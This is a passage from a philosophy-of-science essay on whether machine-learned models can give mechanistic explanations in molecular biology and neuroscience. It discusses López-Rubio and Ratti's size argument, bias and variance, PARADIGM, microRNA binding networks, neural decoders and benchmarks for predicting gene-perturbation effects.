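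Asking people to manage without such aids would rule out too much. Feedback often defeats mental simulation, as Levy and Bechtel observe, and a single loop can be enough. Suppose a protein switches off its own gene, but the cell takes some time τ to turn the gene's message into finished protein. Let *y* be the amount of protein above its steady level. In the simplest equation for such a loop, the amount changes at a rate that depends on what it was τ minutes ago:

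$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -k\,y(t-\tau)$$

Here *k* measures how strongly the cell responds. Someone tracing the loop in their head would correctly say that too much protein leads to less production, then too little protein, then more production, and so on, but this doesn't show whether the swings die away or grow. According to the equation, they die away if *k*τ is less than π/2 (about 1.57) and grow if it is more. If *k* is 0.1 per minute, the protein level settles with a delay of 10 minutes, but with a delay of 20 minutes it swings more and more widely until something outside the equation stops it.

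This mechanism has one protein and one gene, and hardly anybody could find the threshold without mathematics. The ring of three genes and the cyanobacterial clock pose similar problems. If a model had to be simple enough to run in one's head, none of these mechanisms would count as explained, and Ratti and López-Rubio would have to exclude many of the small mechanisms that biologists regard as their best successes.

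They could instead allow equations and simulations that teach people something they can use afterwards. A biologist who has solved the equation a few times knows that a longer delay or a stronger response makes lasting swings more likely, and can apply this to a new mutant without calculating anything. De Regt asks for this kind of understanding, which resembles the rule about gears. The requirement would then exclude models that yield no such rules however often people run them. Large models are more likely to be excluded, especially if their parts don't form groups or if many of them act jointly.

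## The argument that larger learned models explain less

A biologist who draws a mechanism by hand can stop adding parts when the diagram becomes hard to follow. A biologist who uses machine learning has a reason to carry on, because a model with more to work with may predict better. Ratti and López-Rubio think that this leads biologists towards models too large to explain anything. They set out the argument in 2018, and López-Rubio and Ratti added a statistical case for it in a paper that appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2021. It runs roughly as follows:

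1. A model can become a mechanistic explanation only if it is intelligible.
2. A model is intelligible only if its user can plan build-it tests with it.
3. The more components a model has, the harder it is to plan such tests, and with very many components nobody can.
4. Learned models predict better when they include more variables.
5. So the better a learned model predicts, the less chance anyone has of turning it into an explanation.

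López-Rubio and Ratti also hold that a mechanistic model must make successful predictions. This seems to contradict the conclusion, but they use "prediction" in two senses. A mechanistic model predicts what will happen if somebody alters a part, whereas a learned model predicts the output for a new case of the same kind as its training cases. For example, a network might predict phage infections from a bacterium's stage of growth without indicating what would happen if an experimenter removed an enzyme.

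Premises 1 to 3 would apply equally to a huge diagram that biologists drew themselves. Only premise 4 is about machine learning. The conclusion follows only if the "variables" in premise 4 are the "components" in premise 3. Ratti and López-Rubio can assume this in their 2018 paper because they discuss an algorithm whose variables stand for molecules and their interactions. The later paper is about machine learning in general, where a variable may be a borrower's income or the price of a house.

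### Bias and variance

López-Rubio and Ratti support premise 4 with a standard result in statistics. Let *y* be the quantity to predict, and suppose that it equals some function *f*(*x*) of the inputs plus random noise with variance σ². A learning algorithm takes a sample of cases and produces a model, $\hat f$, that approximates *f*. A different sample would have produced a slightly different model, so the prediction $\hat f(x)$ varies from sample to sample. Averaged over samples and noise, the squared error is

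$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big]=\sigma^2+\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]-f(x)\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat f(x)-\mathbb{E}[\hat f(x)]\big)^2\Big]$$

No model can remove the noise, σ². The middle term is the square of the bias, which is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the prediction changes with the sample. The error is the sum of the noise, the gap between the truth and the average prediction, and the gap between the average prediction and the actual one. Squaring this sum and averaging gives the equation. The cross terms average to zero because the noise is unrelated to the sample and the prediction's deviations from its own average cancel out.

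López-Rubio and Ratti give the example of forecasting tomorrow's midnight temperature everywhere on Earth from today's midnight readings at every weather station. One model averages all the readings and predicts that average for the whole planet. Another divides the surface into 510 patches of about a million square kilometres and predicts each patch's temperature from the stations inside it. A third does the same with 510,000 patches of about 1,000 square kilometres.

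Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,200 evenly spread stations, whose readings vary randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The average of *n* readings then has a variance of 4/*n*. For the global average the variance is only 0.0004, but if that average is 15 °C and a polar region is usually at −45 °C, the squared bias there is 3,600. With 510 patches, each average uses 20 readings, so the variance rises to 0.2 while the bias falls sharply. With 510,000 patches, the bias is smaller still, but the average for a patch with one station has a variance of 4, and 49 out of 50 patches have no station.

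The best number of patches is therefore somewhere in between, unless more data can bring the variance down. López-Rubio and Ratti say that machine learning does this, using a complex model to keep the bias low and a very large sample to keep the variance low.

That is a good account of why large samples make complex models practical, but it doesn't show that better prediction needs more input variables. All three models take the readings from every station as input and differ only in their number of patches. The example makes it easy to confuse variables with samples, because López-Rubio and Ratti count each station as an input variable but also treat a change in its readings as a change in the training data.

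They give a cleaner version in a note. A model predicts tomorrow's temperature at one station by averaging that station's readings for the same date in earlier years. If the temperature on that date varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the average has a variance of 1.6 °C² with ten years of records and 0.4 °C² with forty. The extra data improve the model without making it harder to understand, because it is still an average of one station's readings.

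In a table of data, samples are the rows and variables are the columns. López-Rubio and Ratti move from rows to columns when they say that "we have no choice but to make the model more complex" by supplying more training data, and that this usually means more variables. Rows and columns do often increase together, because computers that can handle many rows can also handle many columns, and a modeller with more rows can add columns that would otherwise raise the variance. But this is only how people tend to use machine learning, and a modeller who wants an intelligible model can collect more rows without adding columns.

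In some research, scientists can't choose how many variables a model has. López-Rubio and Ratti mention that when biologists model molecular networks, the number of variables is the number of compounds they have detected.

### PARADIGM

Ratti and López-Rubio's main example is PARADIGM, an algorithm from 2010 that estimates which pathways a patient's genetic changes have disrupted. A pathway is a set of molecules that interact to carry out a process in the cell. Many pathways have too many members for anyone to remember, and different mutations in different patients can disrupt the same pathway.

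The algorithm starts with a pathway diagram from a database. Each node stands for something in the cell, such as a gene, an RNA message or a protein complex. A node can be activated (+1), normal (0) or deactivated (−1). A connection is positive if one thing promotes another and negative if it suppresses it.

The algorithm finds a node's expected state by counting votes from the nodes that influence it. Each vote is the state of the influencing node multiplied by the sign of the connection. Suppose two activated proteins promote a gene and a third activated protein suppresses it. The votes are +1, +1 and −1, so the gene's expected state is activated. If the suppressor were deactivated, its vote would be (−1) × (−1) = +1, and all three votes would be +1.

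Some connections instead use the highest or lowest state among several nodes. The lowest is appropriate for a protein complex that works only if all its parts do, because a single deactivated part then produces a vote of −1.

Measurements on the patient provide evidence about some of the states. The algorithm uses these measurements and the connections to estimate the most probable values of the other, hidden states, but it doesn't always find the most probable overall combination.

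Evidence about a hidden state can come from upstream or downstream in the pathway. *PARADIGM-SHIFT predicts the function of mutations in multiple cancers*, a follow-up by the same group, uses both to judge what a mutation does. The method estimates a gene's activity once from its regulators and once from its targets. If the gene should be active given its regulators, but its targets behave as if it were not, the mutation has probably disabled the gene.

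PARADIGM leaves out nearly everything that Machamer and colleagues would call an activity. A negative connection shows that one protein suppresses another, but not whether it does so by cutting it, tagging it or blocking its way. Three states are too few to represent amounts. The diagram also has no timescale, so PARADIGM could represent the three arrows of the feed-forward loop but not the 30-minute delay.

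The algorithm doesn't discover connections either. Ratti and López-Rubio quote its makers as saying that it doesn't try to infer interactions missing from the database. In a later paper, López-Rubio and Ratti say that PARADIGM does learn the structure of the interactions, but the makers' description seems more reliable. PARADIGM is therefore an odd example of machine learning producing a model too complicated to explain anything, because biologists had already worked out the complicated part, the causal connectivity, and the algorithm only estimates which parts of it are active in a particular patient.

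In the later paper, López-Rubio and Ratti also attribute PARADIGM's lack of intelligibility to its inability to find the specific mechanisms behind the interactions. That may be true, but their complaint is that the model leaves out activities, and it would do so with any number of nodes, even four.

The evidence that PARADIGM improves with size is weak. Ratti and López-Rubio say that a larger model "might yield better predictions", and in the next sentence conclude that the algorithm will perform better with more components. They give no measurements. An extra node could well help by connecting a hidden state to something measurable, but it could also spread an error to its neighbours if the database is wrong about the connection.

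*MPAC*, which presents a newer method for inferring pathway activity, gives some support to a related claim by arguing that combining several kinds of data reflects the biology more accurately than relying on one. But the extra data can be about the same genes. A laboratory might measure how many copies of a gene a tumour has, how much RNA it makes from them and how much protein results. This gives the algorithm three input variables for that gene instead of one, without adding another gene for a biologist to keep track of.

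### What counts as size

López-Rubio and Ratti define a model's size as the number of elements it contains. They distinguish this from its level of abstraction, which depends on what the smallest elements are. In a model of the circulation, for example, the smallest elements might be blood vessels or individual blood cells. They say they are interested only in size, and they compare small models that people made by hand with large ones that algorithms produced.

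But an "element" of a learned model could be an input variable, a parameter or something that stands for a real component of the target, and these numbers can be very different. Take the earlier imaginary model that predicts infection from the amounts of the two restriction enzymes, *M* and *R*. It has two input variables and three parameters. Replacing the formula with a neural network that has one layer of 1,000 units would raise the number of parameters to 4,001:

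$$2\times 1000 + 1000 + 1000 + 1 = 4001$$

These are the weights on the two inputs, a constant for each unit, the weights on the units' outputs and a final constant. The network still has two inputs, and the mechanism still has two enzymes. A biologist could plot the network's predictions for every combination of *M* and *R* as a coloured map on one sheet of paper, and that map would contain all the network's information about infections. The other 3,998 parameters would make the map more accurate without making it harder to read.

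A model might predict how aggressive a tumour is by adding up the activity of 20,000 genes, each multiplied by its own weight. Despite its size, the formula is very easy to use, because anybody can see how much the prediction would change if one number changed. But a biologist couldn't use it to work out what would happen in a tumour after somebody switched off one gene, since that would alter the activity of other genes, and the model has no information about which. The same limitation would apply if the model used only ten genes.

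So a large model can be easy to work with, and a model of any size can lack causal connectivity. López-Rubio and Ratti themselves accept that small models can be unintelligible. They compare two models for predicting osteoporosis. One uses only age and assumes that risk rises with it in a straight line. The other also uses sex, family history, body weight, smoking, alcohol, medications and a few more factors, which interact in ways that aren't obvious. They call the second model "necessarily" less intelligible, although it has only about eleven input variables. They add that the relation between even a few variables can be too complex to write down in intelligible terms.

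Premise 3 is therefore more about how many parts a user has to consider jointly than about size. The bar-graph experiments suggested that build-it tests are hard to plan when there are many such parts. López-Rubio and Ratti would then need to show that better predictions require more *joint* influences. That may well be true of tumours, but it doesn't follow from the number of variables.

### Very large networks

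According to the textbook account of bias and variance, a model that is too simple misses real patterns, while one that is too flexible fits the noise in its training data. If so, the error on new cases should fall and then rise in a U shape as a model grows. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, traces the idea's influence in machine learning to a 1992 paper by Geman and colleagues, who wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance".

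Bias and variance add up in the equation for squared error, but this doesn't imply that reducing one must increase the other. Neal tested the claim on networks with a single layer of units between input and output, using pictures of handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects, as well as a simple curve-fitting task. For each layer width, Neal trained 50 networks, each on a different resampling of the training data, and measured their bias (how far their average prediction was from the truth) and variance (how much their predictions varied). Both fell as the networks became wider.

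Neal also re-examined Geman and colleagues' measurements. In their experiments with neural networks, variance fell among the larger networks, which they attributed to problems with training. Their results for older methods, such as predicting from a case's nearest neighbours, did show a clear trade-off. The textbook account therefore holds for some methods but not for all.

The error often follows a curve called double descent. It first traces the textbook U, peaks when the model is just large enough to fit every training case exactly, and then falls again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes this mainly to the variance. At the peak, the model has barely enough freedom to pass through all the training points, noise included, so small changes in the data can make it swing wildly between them. A much larger model can pass through the same points in many ways, and if the training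 method tends to choose a smooth one, the variance falls. The same work also notes that larger models do not always do better, since the curve depends on the noise and the training method, among other things.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows that none of this is unique to neural networks. One of its examples is a polynomial with terms up to *x*¹⁵⁰. The fitting procedure penalises large coefficients, more heavily for higher powers of *x*, so it uses high powers only if the data require them. It returns a straight line when the points lie on one, but it can also fit every point in pure noise. The polynomial has 151 coefficients in both cases, so counting them would not distinguish the simple result from the complicated one.

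Wilson proposes to measure a trained model's complexity by how far it can be compressed. If *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the trained model, and the model makes errors on a fraction $\hat R$ of *n* training cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate *R* satisfies

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 training cases, a *K* of 5,000 bits and 95% confidence, the square root is about 0.19, so a model that makes no errors in training would get at most about 19% of new cases wrong. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so the guarantee is the same for a thousand parameters as for a hundred million if *K* is the same.

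Not everyone thinks this explains why large networks predict well. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn point out that the classical theory had theorems connecting the simplicity of a whole class of models to good predictions. They argue that newer accounts call some property of an individual model "simplicity" and rely on that name, instead of a theorem, to connect the property to good predictions. Wilson's inequality is itself a theorem, but a similar one holds for any ranking of models fixed in advance, including one that puts complicated models first. The inequality therefore doesn't explain why models with short descriptions should suit the real world.

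Nobody in this debate thinks that the number of parameters in a trained model measures how complicated its predictions are. A short description doesn't make a model intelligible either, as the one-line equation for delayed feedback shows.

This research strengthens premise 4 of López-Rubio and Ratti's argument if the premise is about parameters, because a larger network can predict better even without more data. But premise 4 then no longer connects with premise 3, since the parameters of a network aren't parts of a cell. A network that classifies colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input variables whether it has ten thousand parameters or ten billion, and adding parameters doesn't change how many parts the photographed objects have. Someone who wanted to know how the network reaches its answers would have to deal with the parameters, but they would be trying to explain the network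 rather than the objects.

### The Cancer Genome Atlas

López-Rubio and Ratti also looked for the trade-off in practice by examining 43 publications from The Cancer Genome Atlas. This project ran from 2005 to 2016 and used large-scale sequencing and machine learning to find the genetic changes in many types of tumour. Of the 43 publications, 31 came from the main project and 12 combined data from several cancers. López-Rubio and Ratti expected to find no full mechanistic explanation of a cancer, meaning an account that starts from a particular type of tumour and describes how its parts produced it. They also expected the predictive models to serve other purposes.

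They sorted the publications by aim:

| Group | Aim | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| Main studies | Catalogue the mutations associated with a tumour | 6 |
| Main studies | Also place the mutated genes in known pathways | 10 |
| Main studies | Also sketch mechanisms for a few of the genes | 15 |
| Cross-cancer studies | Find patterns of mutation across cancers | 4 |
| Cross-cancer studies | Find abstract mechanisms that several cancers may share | 6 |
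| Cross-cancer studies | Develop algorithms | 2 |

Both expectations were correct. Even the 15 studies that sketched mechanisms did so only for a handful of genes, not for the whole tumour. Some tested experimentally whether a gene contributed to the cancer, which López-Rubio and Ratti describe as one piece of a very complex puzzle.

The predictive models were useful in other ways. One algorithm can sort tumours into groups with similar mutations, and another can assign a new patient's tumour to one of the groups. This can help with diagnosis even if nobody knows what the mutations do, and tumours in the same group need not have the same mechanism.

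The survey has no comparison group, so it can't show that machine learning is responsible for the missing explanations. Most papers in traditional molecular biology don't explain a whole cancer either. They typically show that one protein affects another or that a mutation changes what a protein does, and a full explanation would have to combine a great many such results. To support their argument, López-Rubio and Ratti would need to compare the project's publications with cancer papers from the same years that used little or no machine learning, and could also check whether the mechanisms in those papers are more complete.

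López-Rubio and Ratti could also have compared the studies within their survey, since they recorded the number of tumours and algorithms in each. If machine learning on more data makes explanation harder, the studies with the most tumours and algorithms should contain the fewest mechanism sketches, but the paper does not report whether they do. It mentions one study of 66 tumours of an uncommon kidney cancer and another of 817 breast tumours, both among the 15 that sketched mechanisms. These two studies do not support the argument, though two are too few to prove much.

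López-Rubio and Ratti reject a more charitable reading of the 15 studies, in which machine learning picked out a few promising genes and biologists then began to work out what those genes do. They argue that this reading misses the point of the algorithms, which is to capture the complexity of the whole system. A biologist who concentrates on a few genes loses that complexity, and with it much of the predictive power.

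López-Rubio and Ratti are right about the loss, but biologists have always explained cells a piece at a time. The model of restriction ignores almost everything else that a bacterium does, yet it is one of their examples of a good explanation. Explaining a few genes also doesn't require anyone to discard the large predictive model. A hospital can use it to classify tumours while a laboratory uses the smaller model to plan experiments. López-Rubio and Ratti accept that the two kinds of molecular biology can coexist, so the trade-off applies at most to what a single model can do.

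### "Not even in principle"

López-Rubio and Ratti say that biologists who want the best machine-learning performance "cannot even in principle" produce full mechanistic explanations, and that this is not a limit of technology. Elsewhere they say only that a learned model is "very unlikely" to become an explanation. The difference matters because the first claim would also apply to future scientists with better tools.

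López-Rubio and Ratti argue from the limits of human memory and from their epistemic view of explanation. The evidence about memory suggests that one unaided person couldn't work out how hundreds of genes jointly produce a tumour, but it doesn't show that a group of laboratories using simulations couldn't. To establish that, they would have to show that neither dividing the work nor using tools could ever make up for a small working memory.

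Another reading of "in principle" makes the claim much more plausible, but on that reading the model's size doesn't matter. A learned model associates inputs with outputs and usually contains nothing about the steps between them, so nobody could extract those steps from the model alone, however good their memory was. This is as true of the three-parameter model of infection as of a network with billions of parameters.

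But someone with other knowledge can supply the missing steps. López-Rubio and Ratti give the example of a correlation between a disease and mutations in *PTEN* or *KRAS*, two genes that cancer biologists know well. Since biologists already know which processes these genes can set off, they can propose a chain of events from the mutation to the disease and test it. They know where to look because of the learned model. López-Rubio and Ratti correctly insist that the algorithm did not produce the explanation, though microscopes don't produce explanations either.

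López-Rubio and Ratti acknowledge that methods such as Bayesian networks, which represent dependencies between variables as a graph, can learn causal relations from data, not just correlations. They object that the graph does not describe the mechanism behind each causal link. But they define organisation as causal connectivity, so a correct causal graph would provide much of what they say a list of genes lacks, though biologists would still have to find the activities.

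The argument's remaining claim is about biology. López-Rubio and Ratti believe that the processes behind diseases like cancer are so complex that any model simple enough to understand will leave out too much to predict well. In their terms, its bias will always be high. If they are right, biologists will often have to choose between a model that predicts and a model that explains. But whether a simple model can predict nearly as well as a large one depends on the tumour, and researchers can find out by building both and comparing them on new patients.

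## Learned models as explanations of living systems

Biologists can sometimes combine a model that predicts with a model that explains instead of choosing between them. Gross makes this reply to López-Rubio and Ratti in *The Explanatory Role of Machine Learning in Molecular Biology*, and complains that philosophers tend to treat machine learning and older methods as competing approaches. In practice, laboratories often use a learned model as one part of a larger study.

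A learned model might predict the effect of an intervention, such as switching off a gene, or help a person see why the intervention has that effect. Or it might do neither, and only supply a number to a mechanistic model that biologists built by other means. A model that succeeds at one of these may fail at the others.

### A network that supplies one number

Gross's example concerns microRNAs, RNA molecules about 22 letters long that reduce the activity of particular genes. To make a protein, a cell first copies the protein's gene into a longer molecule called messenger RNA. The microRNA, held by a protein called Argonaute, pairs with a matching site on the messenger RNA, and the cell then destroys that messenger RNA faster. MicroRNAs probably target most human genes, but biologists could not predict well how much a given microRNA would reduce a given gene's activity.

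That depends largely on how tightly the microRNA binds to sites on the messenger. The usual rules for RNA pairing predict this poorly, because Argonaute changes how its microRNA binds. So McGeary, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *The biochemical basis of microRNA targeting efficacy*, measured the binding directly. For each of six microRNAs, they loaded purified Argonaute with the microRNA, mixed it with a large pool of random RNA, caught the bound molecules on a filter and sequenced them. By repeating this at five concentrations of Argonaute, they estimated how tightly the microRNA binds to each of 262,144 twelve-letter sequences.

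They learned a good deal from these measurements before using any machine learning. For example, changing the two letters on either side of a site can alter its binding about 100-fold. Sites next to As and Us bind best, apparently because the other letters, especially G, help the messenger fold up and hide the site.

McGeary and colleagues then wrote down an explicit model of how binding reduces a gene's activity. In slightly simplified form, it is

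$$N=\sum_i \frac{a}{a+K_i},\qquad \frac{\text{messenger with the microRNA}}{\text{messenger without it}}=\frac{1}{1+bN}$$

Here *a* is the concentration of free Argonaute carrying the microRNA. $K_i$ is the dissociation constant of site *i*, the concentration at which Argonaute would occupy that site half the time, so a small $K_i$ means tight binding. *N* is the average number of Argonautes on each messenger, and each Argonaute adds *b* times the normal rate of destruction. The best fit for *b* was 1.8.

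This model easily passes the usability test. Suppose a messenger has two sites, and Argonaute occupies each one half the time. *N* is 1, and the messenger falls to 1/2.8 (about 36%) of its usual level. If a biologist destroys one site, *N* drops to 0.5 and the messenger recovers to about 53%. The user can also explain the recovery, since a messenger with fewer Argonautes on it is destroyed more slowly.

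Repeating the binding experiment for every microRNA would be impractical, since humans have between 600 and 2,000 of them, according to the estimates Gross gives. The neural network instead predicts the dissociation constant from the first ten letters of a microRNA and a twelve-letter stretch of messenger RNA. That constant then goes into the equations above.

McGeary and colleagues tested the combination on 12 new microRNAs in a different line of human cells. After they added a few other known influences on binding, its predictions accounted for 20% of the variation in how messenger levels changed, compared with 13% for TargetScan, a leading tool that relies on correlations. This is the 50% improvement that Gross reports. Accounting for 20% is still modest, although much of the remaining variation comes from experimental noise and from indirect effects of the genes that the microRNA represses.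 McGeary and colleagues estimate that they explained about half of the variation due to direct effects.

### Can the network stay a black box?

Nobody can easily say how the network arrives at a dissociation constant. Gross argues that this doesn't matter, because every explanation stops somewhere. Machamer and colleagues say that mechanistic explanations "bottom out" at a level that a field takes for granted, and biologists who study gene regulation seldom ask how each letter of the sequence contributes to binding. Gross adds that these biologists would happily accept the same model with measured dissociation constants, even though a measurement doesn't explain why a site binds tightly either.

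The appeal to what biologists usually ask is open to Franklin-Hall's objection that it describes scientists' habits without justifying them. But Woodward's check for irrelevant detail gives Gross a better argument. If two sites have different sequences but the same dissociation constant, and the microRNA represses their messenger RNAs equally, the model does not need the sequences. This was roughly true of the sites that McGeary and colleagues measured. For each of the six microRNAs, binding strength accounted for 80% to 97% of the differences in average repression between site types.

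A site within the protein-coding part of a messenger acts as though it bound 5.5 times more weakly, presumably because the cell's protein-making machinery gets in the way. The biochemical model includes this effect as a separate term, so the user can see it. The black box is therefore harmless when explaining why a microRNA represses one gene more than another. It would leave a serious gap in an explanation of why the neighbouring letters matter, but that explanation came from the measurements.

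The network's output may not be a true dissociation constant. McGeary and colleagues trained the network and the biochemical model together to fit both the binding measurements and the changes in messenger levels in cells. They had data from cells for 16 microRNAs but had measured binding for only five of those. For the other 11, training could adjust the predicted binding however best fit the changes in messenger levels. If the biochemical model left out something that protects certain messengers, the network could have compensated by predicting weaker binding, and its output would then partly reflect that omission rather than binding strength.

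The network's success in a second cell line makes this less worrying, especially since the network also succeeded on genes that were inactive in the first. But something that protects messenger RNAs in both cell lines could still have distorted the numbers. To rule that out, researchers could measure the binding of a new microRNA in a test tube and compare the results with the network's predictions. Whether Gross's comparison of the network to a measuring instrument holds depends on the result of that test.

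Gross also makes the bolder claim that a network like this could amount to a theory of microRNA binding. One objection is that networks often fail outside the range of their training data. Gross cites an example from Kawamleh's 2021 paper on climate science, in which networks that replaced detailed models of clouds failed at temperatures absent from their training data. Gross replies that temperatures can always go beyond the previous range, whereas there are only finitely many short RNA sequences. That is true, but six microRNAs are a small sample of those sequences, and a network can perform badly even on a finite set if its training cases are unrepresentative.

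McGeary and colleagues suggest that a future network might predict repression from whole messenger RNA sequences, and *miRBind2 enables sequence-only prediction of miRNA binding and transcript repression* presents a more recent network of roughly this sort. If a network predicted repression directly from sequence, the black box would include the step that biologists wanted to explain, and Gross's defence would no longer apply, however accurate the predictions were.

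López-Rubio and Ratti could accept most of this, since the explanation is in the biochemical model and not in the network. They would find it harder to accept that the more mechanistic model also predicted better. With measured binding for five microRNAs, the basic biochemical model accounted for 34% of the variation, compared with 28% for a version of TargetScan that McGeary and colleagues had retrained on similar data. There was no trade-off between prediction and explanation in this case, though a single case can't refute a general one.

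### Opacity and weak evidence

A biologist could resolve the doubt about the dissociation constants without learning anything about the inside of the network, so the doubt is not really about opacity. The philosopher Emily Sullivan makes this point generally in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022). Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty" limits understanding, meaning the extent to which scientists lack evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to be about.

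Sullivan's main example is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from patients' electronic health records. Doctors may find its predictions useful, but they have little independent evidence about which patterns in the records are related to the causes of disease. Sullivan contrasts it with a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. That network is just as opaque, but doctors already had good evidence that cancerous moles look different from harmless ones, so the network can add to their understanding of the connection between appearance and disease.

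This seems right, but opacity can make the link harder to establish. Suppose doctors tend to place a ruler next to suspicious moles before photographing them. A network might learn to detect rulers and still do well on test photographs from the same hospital. Someone who could read the network's reasoning would notice this at once, but anyone else would have to suspect it first and then check by adding rulers to pictures of harmless moles.

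A strong link is also not enough for a mechanistic explanation. Even with good evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer, the network doesn't describe how a cell becomes cancerous. Gross objects, on different grounds, that Sullivan considers models that scientists use in isolation, whereas in the microRNA study much of the evidence for the link comes from the measurements and the biochemical model around the network.

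### Predicting and understanding the brain

Neuroscience provides a better case for the trade-off. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that simple models of neurons used to help with both prediction and understanding, but that the most accurate models are now neural networks, which do much less to help even experts understand. The people who build these networks, and know every connection in them, often can't say how the networks reach their predictions.

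One of Chirimuuta's cases is the decoder, a program that lets a paralysed person move a robotic arm or a cursor by thought. Electrodes record neurons in the motor cortex, and the decoder works out which movement the person intends. The population vector algorithm of 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction, $\theta_i$, and that its firing rate depends on the intended direction, $\theta$, as follows:

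$$r_i = r_0 + k\cos(\theta-\theta_i)$$

The decoder draws an arrow in each neuron's preferred direction, with a length equal to the difference between the neuron's firing rate and the baseline $r_0$. If the rate is below the baseline, the arrow points the opposite way. The decoder then adds up the arrows.

Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and the person wants to move diagonally up and to the right, at 45°. The first two neurons fire faster than usual and the other two fire more slowly, so all four arrows point either right or up and add up to exactly 45°. With a fifth neuron that also prefers right, the total shifts to about 34°. Anyone can see without calculating that the total will err towards the direction that too many neurons prefer, which is what de Regt means by intelligibility.

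Neuroscientists now think the algorithm wrongly assumes that firing rates neatly follow a cosine and that preferred directions are evenly spread. The resulting errors are obvious when a decoder reconstructs a movement from old recordings, but they matter less in live use because the person's brain compensates for them. Later decoders also used a prediction of where the movement was heading, which improved accuracy while keeping a simple relation between firing and movement. Neural networks have since improved accuracy further, but nobody can anticipate what they will do as one can with the algorithm's arrows.

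Chirimuuta concludes that understanding does not require a literally true model, since the cruder models provided more understanding. A mechanist would conclude instead that the case doesn't show a conflict between accurate prediction and mechanistic explanation. The cosine formula relates a neuron's firing to a movement, but it doesn't describe the connections that make the neuron fire or the muscles that carry out the movement, so it never met Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement for mechanistic explanations. Neuroscientists who gave up the formula for better predictions did lose an easily understood description, but they didn't lose a mechanistic explanation.

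Chirimuuta gives a reason to think that such formulas explain something. Many neuroscientists regard the brain as an information processor, and on this view such a formula describes the calculation a neuron performs. The cosine formula is a weak example because neuroscientists still disagree about what motor neurons represent, if anything.

### The brain as the solution to a task

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins are more optimistic. In the two parts of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), they argue that some trained networks are both mechanistic models of the brain and intelligible. Their main evidence comes from vision. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that a network trained only to recognise objects in photographs could predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex would respond to new images. They fitted a simple formula to translate the network's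 activity into firing rates but did not adjust the network itself to match the monkey's neurons.

Cao and Yamins argue that a mechanistic model can be abstract, even if its artificial units are nothing like neurons, provided that running it produces the behaviour. They propose to judge how closely a network's parts match the brain's by the standard neuroscientists use to compare two monkeys. No two monkeys have identical neurons, so neuroscientists look for a simple translation between whole groups of neurons in the same area. If a layer of the network corresponds to a monkey's visual area about as well as the same area in another monkey does, Cao and Yamins think it would be unreasonable to demand more.

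Their account of intelligibility differs from the usability test. They accept that nobody can follow millions of connections, but they think we can understand why the connections are as they are. An animal's survival depends on recognising objects, and a hard task leaves few workable solutions, so a network that has to solve the same task is likely to reach a similar solution. Researchers can train another network to find out what would happen if the task, the wiring plan or the experience were different.

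This is a real kind of explanation, similar to explaining a fish's shape by the demands of swimming. But it explains why a mechanism arose, which doesn't tell a biologist what happens when one group of neurons stops working. A researcher could use a network to study that too, by disabling the corresponding units, but the answer is only as good as the match between those units and the neurons.

The claim that hard tasks leave few solutions is also doubtful. Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2019 that standard networks recognised objects largely by texture, whereas people relied on shape. The networks tended to classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Yet they recognised ordinary photographs well, so they could do the task without relying on shape as people do. A closer match may require a harder task or more realistic experience, as Cao and Yamins would expect. But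 then a network's success at a task is weak evidence that it works like a brain, and researchers have to compare the two directly.

In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo took such a comparison beyond passive prediction by using a network to design images that would activate chosen sites in monkeys' visual cortex more strongly than natural images do. The images mostly did. This is impressive control, but the researchers changed only what the monkeys saw, not any component of their brains.

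### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

Biologists have tried to train models to directly predict the effects of interventions on components. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, they can turn a chosen gene up or down in many cells and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many genes, combinations of genes and cell types to test them all, so a model that predicted the untested cases would be useful. Several groups have built large networks for this purpose, and first trained some of them on data from millions of ordinary cells.

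Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep models, including GEARS and scGPT. Their first data set came from a line of leukaemia cells in which experimenters had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. The researchers measured the distance between the predicted and observed activity of the 1,000 most active genes.

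They compared the models with a deliberately simple rule that adds up the separate effects of the two changes. Let $y^{\varnothing}$ be a gene's activity in normal cells, on a logarithmic scale, and let $y^A$ and $y^B$ be its activity after each single change. The rule predicts

$$\hat y^{AB} = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$$

If the gene's normal activity is 5, and the single changes raise it to 6 and 7, the rule predicts 8 for the pair. The rule does not use the pairs in the training data. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this rule.

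The rule is hard to beat partly because it is usually about right. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 clear departures from it among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. A model of how genes work together should be able to predict these departures, but no deep model identified them better than a rule that always predicts no change from normal cells. The models seldom predicted that two changes would have more than the sum of their separate effects, and those predictions were usually wrong.

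For most genes, the predictions of scGPT and two other models also hardly varied with which genes the experimenters had changed. This result is more damaging from a mechanist's point of view because, on Woodward's theory, a causal model must correctly predict what would happen under different interventions. A model that predicts nearly the same outcome for all of them falls far short of that.

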